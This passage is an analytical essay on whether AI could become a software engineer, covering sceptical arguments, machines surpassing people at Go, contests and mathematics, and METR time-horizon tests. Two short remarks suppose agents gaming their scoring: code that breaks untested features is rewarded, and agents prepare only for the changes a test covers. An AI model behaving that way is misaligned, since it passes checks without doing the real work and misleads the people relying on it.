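The programs of Dreyfus's day followed explicit logical rules, and Rapaport grants that Dreyfus may have been partly right about them. Developers of neural networks, by contrast, do not write down the knowledge that a network uses, and usually cannot say afterwards what patterns it relies on. Rapaport observes that this opacity, which people often count as a defect, resembles the unwritten knowledge that Dreyfus thought machines would lack. Dreyfus himself allowed that the brain might be a mechanism that does not follow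 symbolic rules, so Chalmers's reply covers his argument too. Dreyfus made a serious argument against the methods of the 1960s, but it does not refute any of the four conclusions about machine engineers today.

### Minds too complex to model

The computer scientist Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the mind is entirely physical but argue that nobody will ever have the mathematics to reproduce it. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) contrasts systems that equations can capture with complex systems, such as organisms and societies. The parts of a complex system affect one another, its behaviour depends on context, it never settles into equilibrium, and its range of possible states keeps changing. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. If nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system, no amount of computing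 power will reproduce what a human being does.

The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases at once. They borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all possible outcomes grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much money after every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). Someone who starts with £100 will typically have about 52 pence after a hundred rounds, although a few extremely lucky outcomes raise the average across all possible outcomes to about £13,150.

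Landgrebe and Smith connect this to how machines learn. Training reduces a model's average error on *n* known examples, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*), where *f* is the model, *xᵢ* an input, *yᵢ* the correct output and ℓ a measure of the error. The theory guarantees that a low average will carry over to new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing cases from outside the old distribution, so the guarantee never applies. For example, a system trained only on the first year of the library's bookings would have had no data to suggest that bookings would ever stop being one hour long.

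Landgrebe and Smith describe a real problem, but their appeal to ergodicity does not support their conclusion. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet one sentence describes it completely and a computer can easily calculate both averages. They say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. A process can also be non-ergodic without its distribution changing at all. Suppose somebody picks one of two coins, one biased towards heads and the other towards tails, and tosses it for ever. The long-run share of heads depends on which coin was picked, so the process is non-ergodic, but anyone who watches for a while can learn which coin it is and predict accordingly. Where the distribution does change, the learner loses a guarantee, but it will not necessarily fail.

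A human engineer has no such guarantee either. The library's programmer learned from a year of one-hour bookings, and the ninety-minute ones then exposed an assumption in three places. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. That exempts people from the argument, but it also means that at least one physical system copes with a changing world even though nobody has an adequate model of the system or the world. Rapaport, replying to earlier versions of their case, asked what about people lets them overcome the limits.

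Landgrebe and Smith could answer that brains do not run algorithms. They would then need to explain why an algorithm could not get similar results another way, and the lack of a mathematical model of the brain does not explain this. Developers who train a network write a rule for adjusting its parameters, and they do not need a theory of how people think. Landgrebe and Smith count the trained network as a model, but only a partial one, good at things like mostly correct syntax. Experiments are needed to find out how much software engineering a partial model can do.

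Rapaport's main criticism is that Landgrebe and Smith infer that the job is impossible from the inadequacy of known methods. They list what a machine would have to do, survey the known mathematical methods and find none adequate, but their argument is missing the premise that there can be no other methods. Rapaport says that before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, a physicist could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever understand the motion of the planets. Smith told him that such optimism was like defending perpetual motion machines. Rapaport replied that physicists have independent arguments against perpetual motion, whereas the existence of such arguments against AI is the point in dispute. In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith do assert the missing premise, saying they do not think that the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes. Rapaport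 notes that the specialists they had cited on complex systems describe such systems as algorithmic and reject the view that nobody will ever understand them.

The essay is stronger against a quick appeal to physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, and showed that the machine would have to be a quantum computer. If he is right, a computer could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Nobody could measure all that. Chalmers's emulation argument requires much less, because the emulation only has to behave approximately as the brain does, but nobody yet knows which details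 a builder could safely leave out.

They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. That would matter for forecasting, but one path would be enough for an employer who wanted a software engineer, since each human engineer also follows only one path.

Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once somebody knows its dynamics. Their argument, if sound, would therefore not rule out machine engineers in principle, but it would rule out people ever building them by any method.

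They also predict that language models will fail on sequences of tokens (fragments of text) that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because almost every long program is a new sequence. They also report that models still achieve lower but measurable results on tests that developers have protected against leaks into the training data. They criticise a well-known coding benchmark, but accept that a flawed test does not show that the ability is missing. In a footnote, they even call language models very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output.

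### Learning that would take too long

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that the mind is a computation, and even that a program with human-like behaviour exists. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they set out to prove that nobody could find such a program in a realistic time by learning from examples.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟, which pairs situations with things that people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K* that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of human-like ones in situation *s*,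 a program that picks at random succeeds with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. Her program *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. She need not succeed every time, only with some probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ can be small, but they must be "non-negligible", which means that they shrink no faster than 1/*nᵈ* for some fixed *d*.

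The Ingenia theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can solve every case of an intractable problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. For comparison, when *n* is 100, a method that needs *n*² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2*ⁿ* takes about 10³⁰.

The proof works by reduction. It shows that if AI-by-Learning were easy, then a problem known to be hard, Perfect-vs-Chance, would be easy too. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a set of examples, each pairing a string of *n* binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts the single digit perfectly, or no program of that size predicts it appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved this problem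 intractable in 2022.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the digits as behaviours. They would run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best. If the best program did clearly better than chance, a perfect program must exist, and if not, none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but that problem has no fast solution, so there can be no fast learning method.

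Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades can at best be "decoys" that differ from people in a vast number of situations. They extend this conclusion to abilities such as language and problem-solving. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because putting the pieces together would be intractable too.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) accepts the mathematics of the reduction but denies that it applies to people. Guerzhoy objects that 𝒟 changes its meaning during the argument. It is the distribution of human behaviour in the story of Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can generate examples from. A method that learned human behaviour well might be useless on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard,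 and then nobody could use it to solve that problem. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew in outline. For instance, the output of a cryptographic hash function follows a simple rule that is designed to be hard to recover from examples.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things machines can already learn. If photographs and their labels take the place of situations and behaviours, the same reasoning implies that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, yet a neural network did this well in 2012. The reasoning would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

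Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people rarely write random strings of letters. A learning method can have built-in tendencies, called inductive biases, that suit the structure of its subject, as the network that learned ImageNet did. Similarly, children learn from the people around them with brains that evolution has prepared for such learning.

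The proof might be repaired by arguing that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so human behaviour may include the hard patterns after all. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps, and that removing them makes the task artificial, like predicting a coded message without the key. Software projects record many such steps, including code, tests and the messages that explain each change.

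Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), a survey of the sceptics' arguments, also treats the van Rooij argument as a flawed proof. Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

The theorem also concerns a different task from the one that matters for software. Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce human behavior from examples of it. A developer of coding agents wants programs that work, and can use test results as well as examples. A repair that no human would have thought of counts against Dr. Ingenia's program but may work well in the library. If the theorem did apply to engineering skill, it would refute the conclusions that present methods will produce machine engineers and that they will come soon. It would also make it very doubtful that people could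 build them at all, though van Rooij and colleagues accept that human-like programs are possible in principle.

### The case against language models

Many researchers who expect human-level machines doubt that language models will lead to them. If they are right, that refutes only the conclusion about present methods, though AI software engineers may also take longer to develop.

Sceptics appeal to five kinds of limit: a task might be uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable, beyond what a given kind of network can represent, or not a computation at all. The differences matter because some limits are easier to get round than others. For example, a task that no system can learn from text alone might be learnable from text and test results together, but no ordinary computer can perform an uncomputable task.

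One argument is that networks are limited in what they can represent. A typical language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so it cannot work through an arbitrarily long computation in one step. But a coding agent can write a program, run it and store the results in a file. Landgrebe and Smith do not think representation is the bottleneck either. They cite proofs that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy, but point out that these proofs do not show that training will find the right parameters.

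Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays acceptable with probability (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000. LeCun favours systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan.

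The formula holds only if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Coding agents can often correct their errors because they run the code they write. Suppose a job has twenty steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If it corrects nothing, it finishes the job without error 36% of the time. If tests expose 90% of the failed steps and the agent retries each of those once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 86%. The remaining failures are mostly faults that no test exposed, like the one in the library's monthly report. LeCun's argument is therefore weak where software has good tests and stronger where it does not.

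Another objection is that a model trained on text learns the form of language without its meaning. Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made this case in 2020. They argued, for example, that a model trained on a vast amount of Java code, without any sample inputs or outputs, could not learn what the programs do. But developers can avoid this problem by letting a model run programs and training it on the results. The objection has more force for deciding what to build, because running code can't show what the head librarian means by "repeat visitors". Even there, an agent can ask her, show her a draft report and see what she corrects.

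Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to imitate what people say rather than learning from the results of their own actions. He said they have no goal in the world by which an action could be judged right or wrong. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models.

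This applies most clearly to a model that has learned only to predict text. Coding agents also go through reinforcement learning, so they learn from the results of their actions. Sutton's point about continual learning is harder to answer. Developers usually stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it. A human engineer who had looked after the library's system for five years would remember the trouble over ninety-minute bookings and be wary of the next change to opening hours. A coding agent with fixed parameters has to find that history again in the code or in notes each time it starts work. Good notes may be enough, as they often are when one human engineer takes over from another. Some of the methods in Zhou and colleagues' survey also retrain a model on its own past work.

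## Skills in which machines have already passed people

Machines have reached human level in several skills, so we can check whether they stalled there, as they should have if human performance were a natural limit. How far each case applies to software engineering depends on how the system acquired the skill, how long that took and how people checked its results.

### Chess and Go

Computers have played complete games of chess since the late 1950s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Deep Blue learned very little itself; engineers and grandmasters worked out its rules for judging a position, and special chips examined around 200 million positions a second. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a program running on an ordinary computer, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, without losing a game. Computers took about forty years to match the best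 human player and about ten more to put their superiority beyond dispute.

Machines took longer to surpass people at Go, because nobody could write good rules for judging a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. It beat a professional in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

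*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned without human games, starting from the rules and random moves. Its neural network takes a position and estimates who will win and how likely each possible move is to be chosen. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to explore about 1,600 continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network would alone. After the game, training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its predictions of the winner closer to the actual result, so the next search starts from better guesses.

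After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on expert human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, was the stronger player within 24 hours of starting to train.

Superhuman Go programs still had weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to find flaws in KataGo, a later Go program far stronger than any person. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by luring it into losing a large ring of stones. Human players learned to use the same method. An AI software engineer could likewise outperform people on average and still make a mistake that a novice would catch.

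### Doing better than the examples

AlphaGo Zero could practise with only the rules of the game, whereas coding agents start from human writing and code. A system that learns by imitating people can still exceed them, up to a point, because different people make different mistakes.

Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. So the majority is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single judge. With enough such judges, the majority is almost always right.

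Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found this effect in chess. For *Transcendence*, they trained networks to predict the next move in online games, using only players rated below a cap. The networks with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 played at about 1,500, provided that they nearly always chose the move they rated most probable. This resembles a vote among the players in the data. Weak players blunder in many different ways, so a sound move usually gets more votes than any one blunder. Much of the gain came from a few positions. A network with a cap of 1,500 did not clearly exceed its players, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its training data. A rating of 1,500 is also far below the best human play.

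Voting helps less when judges make the same errors. Suppose one question in five fools every judge, and each judge is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), but a majority of three is right only 76.6% of the time, and adding more judges can't raise that above 80%. If the judges always erred together, voting would add nothing. If they erred independently but each was right only 40% of the time, voting would make the results worse, because a majority of three would be right 35.2% of the time.

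Different programmers can make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people at two universities independently wrote programs to the same specification. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. A model that learned from a thousand booking systems whose programmers all assumed that bookings last an hour would learn that assumption too.

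A model can also exceed each of the engineers it learns from by combining what they know. One engineer may understand databases and another screen readers for blind users, and a model can learn from both. But neither voting nor combining knowledge is likely to produce a design that no engineer would have proposed.

### Practice with a score

Reinforcement learning can get past that limit because it doesn't need human solutions to copy. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 300 tries will include at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Training reinforces whatever the model did in the successful attempt, which raises its success rate and brings harder problems within reach.

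The method works only if the model succeeds at some tasks from the start, because training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Developers therefore need tasks that range from easy to hard. In Go, self-play provides these automatically, because the program always faces an opponent of its own strength, but developers of coding agents have to find or build them.

The scorer also determines what improves. If the tests don't cover the library's monthly report, training would reward code that breaks the report as much as code that doesn't.

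AI has progressed fastest on tasks where answers can be scored reliably. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI ability and found that progress on three of them, all weighted towards mathematics and programming, had sped up since reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models heavily by reinforcement learning, and the models work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. The fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on that setting, but the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so a change would be hard to detect.

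### Contests in programming and mathematics

Programming contests set precise problems and judge each submitted program by running it on hidden tests. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 produced 11 of the answers, and an experimental model solved the last problem on the ninth submission. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison (2025) said that the first submission was correct for each of the other 11 problems and that the company had not trained any model specifically for the contest.

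OpenAI's systems have improved quickly at competitive programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system ranked in the 49th percentile at the International Olympiad in Informatics in 2024 and in the 98th in 2025, behind five of the 330 human contestants. It also reports that at the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that no human contestant solved. The system scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. It solved one problem only after about three hours and several failed attempts. An OpenAI researcher said the system could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

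AtCoder's other division is a little closer to engineering. Its contestants try to do as well as they can on an open-ended task instead of finding an exact solution, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. An OpenAI system came second to a Polish programmer in that division in 2025. An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI later won a separate AtCoder contest of this kind against 804 people, using $1,300 of computing. But in these contests the organizers set the goal and the scoring, and nobody has to change the winning program years later. According to Understanding AI, human programmers are not obsolete yet.

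Contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), who are under 20, must write complete proofs. Google's system reached a silver-medal score in 2024, solving four of the six problems over two to three days. In 2025 OpenAI's model solved five under the contestants' own time limits, without tools or internet access. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing per question (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). In 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored the full 42 points, up from 35 for the leading AI entries a year before (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

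Huawei also announced a perfect score. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* notes that seven of the 666 human contestants had full marks too. Since no one can score higher than that, the IMO can show that machines have matched the best contestants, but not that they have passed them. It does show progress on work that a computer cannot mark simply by running it, since the proofs are in ordinary language and people grade them. However, graders can usually agree on whether a proof is complete, while engineers agree much less often on whether a design is good.

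### The Riemann hypothesis

In research mathematics, AI exceeded expectations within months. In June 2026, the best AI model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems, and Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, judged that the models fell short of top mathematicians. In August, an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a related result. The hypothesis was no closer to a solution, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. In October, AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, and human experts were able to work through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

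On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had not managed to prove the hypothesis since Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from the usual estimate. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Within hours, Alessandro Maria Masullo's rival 900-page draft proof, written without AI, also appeared. Four days later, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that mathematicians were still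 working through Masullo's draft.

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why they have full confidence in it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several independent proof checkers accepted the result, including two that come with proofs of their own reliability. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one of the checkers verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

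Correct code can still be incomprehensible. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof for human readers, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof ought to be intelligible and give people insight, and that this one fails on both counts. Whether the hypothesis is true doesn't depend on their complaint or on any later event, but software often has to change after it is written. If the library's booking system were as hard to follow as this proof, every new rule from the council would be a problem, unless a machine could maintain code that people can't understand.

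### Flight, driving and forecasting

Birds had always shown that something heavier than air could fly. George Cayley worked out the basic layout of a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, and the Wright brothers flew one under power in 1903, for 12 seconds on the first attempt. In 1919 an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic without stopping. Aircraft soon surpassed every bird in speed and load, which their builders cared about. They still cannot feed themselves or heal a damaged wing, abilities their builders ignored.

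With flight, the engineers did the learning, and fast tests helped them. After disappointing results with gliders, the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel in 1901 and tested about 200 model wings in it over a couple of months, more than they could have built and flown as gliders in that time.

Progress in driving has been slower. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles over roughly 240 kilometres, and none got further than about 12. The robotaxi company Waymo has since analysed over 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that figure, and also that California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get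 round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Both findings can be true. Most injury crashes happen in ordinary driving, where a car that never gets drunk or sleepy has a large advantage. But a closed freeway is an unusual situation that a human driver understands at a glance. Waymo's cars learn partly from recorded driving and simulation, but the final safety check requires many miles on real roads because serious crashes are rare. At the overall US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 270 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison.

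People have lost most of their lead in forecasting, but machines have not clearly passed them. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, most of which are language models with tools for searching the news. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won the cup before. Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known, but developers can practise on past questions if they keep the answers away from the model.

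### Which of these features software shares

In all these skills there is some agreed way to tell good work from bad, but the time it takes varies enormously.

| Skill | What counts as success | How long a verdict takes |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Winning under fixed rules | Minutes, when a computer plays itself |
| Contest programming | Passing hidden tests | Usually seconds |
| Proof in Lean | A checker accepts every step | Under half an hour for one checker of the Riemann proof |
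| Forecasting | Assigning high probability to what happens | Often weeks or months |
| Driving | Few injuries | Millions of miles |
| Maintainable code | Later changes are cheap and break nothing | Often years |

Much of software engineering belongs near the top of the table. An agent can run code in seconds, fail without hurting anyone, restore the files and try again, on thousands of computers at once. A driving system can do this only in simulation. Where a task has good tests, such as making a slow function faster without changing its output, the precedents of Go and contest programming apply quite directly.

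Deciding what to build is much less like those cases. Experts had agreed in advance on a short, fixed statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so a checker could compare 17 million lines with it. The library never had such a statement, so a program could pass every test written for it and still be the wrong one.

Feedback on long-term design quality comes late, which slows human learning too. An engineer who maintained systems one at a time, for five years each, would see eight outcomes in a forty-year career. Public code archives hold the histories of many thousands of projects, so a machine could study far more outcomes than any person lives through. These histories are imperfect evidence because they show how a team's chosen design turned out, but not how the rejected ones would have.

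Developers might also be able to test quickly whether an agent's code is easy to maintain. They could take an old project, have an agent write the first version, and then ask it to make several years of known changes, one after another, in an afternoon. This would make part of maintainability checkable, but only to the extent that past changes resemble future ones. Agents could also learn to prepare for the kinds of change in the test and neglect others.

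### Is the sample biased towards successes?

Lists of machine wins are selective, since they cover only skills in which machines have passed or nearly passed people. Go alone is still enough to refute the claim that machines always stall at human level. But the number of wins on such a list can't establish that machines will pass people at any given skill, because the skills weren't chosen at random.

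Nuclear fusion is not on the list of successes. We know from the sun that it can release enormous amounts of energy, and physicists have worked on fusion power stations since the 1950s, but none yet supplies a grid. Flight seems like the natural comparison for machine engineers partly because people succeeded in building aircraft.

Publicity adds to the bias, because companies choose which contests to enter and which results to announce, and OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder event that its system won. Known successes will also be mostly in skills with clear scores, because a clear score makes it easier to train a machine in a skill and to see when it has passed people. Williams raises the possibility that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding, because its ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Software engineering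 has something in common with both abstract problems and tasks like planning a wedding.

A list of failures would have the opposite fault, because it would go out of date. A list drawn up in June 2026 could fairly have included research mathematics, based on First Proof. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year someone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

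## Tests of how long a task AI can complete

No test compares people and AI across all of software engineering. The closest substitute is a series of tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human.

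A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take a skilled person. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. This means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work or how long it spends on the tasks.

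### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) set out the original method, which used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from four file names. Another 97, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, take between a minute and about 30 hours. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 without removing any of its features.

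METR then timed people who had relevant expertise but had not seen the task or its code before. The researchers used over 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. In the largest group of tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. METR calculated the length of each task from the successful attempts.

AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and a program scored the results. For tasks scored on a scale, such as how much faster the trading program runs, METR chose a threshold for success.

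The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* and β are numbers that the fitting procedure chooses to match the model's successes and failures as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from ten hours to twenty. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for reading off the horizon at any other success rate, which is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). For 80% this comes to *h*(1/4)^(1/β).

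For example, METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply that β is about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 has an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

How often an agent needs to succeed depends on the work. An agent that succeeds half the time can save an engineer a lot of effort if she can tell at a glance whether a repair is right. But even an 80% success rate is poor if a fault would go unnoticed for months, as in the library's monthly report.

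### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models when METR published its first results in March 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizon doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and March 2025.

METR revised the tests in January 2026. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53 others, leaving 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. Because the newer model's horizon rose and the older ones' fell, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time measured from 2023 onwards fell from 165 days to 131.

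| When METR published the estimate | Model | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | About 7 months, from 2019 |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes (likely range 2h50m to 12h9m) | About 4.3 months, from 2023 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (likely range 5.3 to 66 hours) | |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours | About 3.6 months |

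The wide range for Opus 4.6 came from a shortage of hard tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in a test, its horizon might be just beyond the longest tasks or far beyond them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that by then the tests had few tasks left that were too hard for models, and that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In January she had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low.

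METR built harder tasks, and on 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. That is close to Cotra's original guess but less than the earlier estimates would suggest, since 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, gives more than 50 hours by October. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high, which its range easily allows, or the new tasks are harder for models than old ones of the same length. It's safer not to treat results from the two sets of tests as a single trend.

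Some news reports rounded the new result up. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The result was 27 hours, or about three and a half working days, at a success rate of only 50%.

METR also reported in November that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted its coding and optimisation tasks, which is more direct evidence on whether AI can surpass engineers. A time horizon can't show this by itself, because it gives the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half without comparing that rate with people's. In the largest group of the original tasks, about half the human attempts failed, so a model that succeeds half the time on a hard task may be doing as well as the people did.

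### Tasks that need judgement

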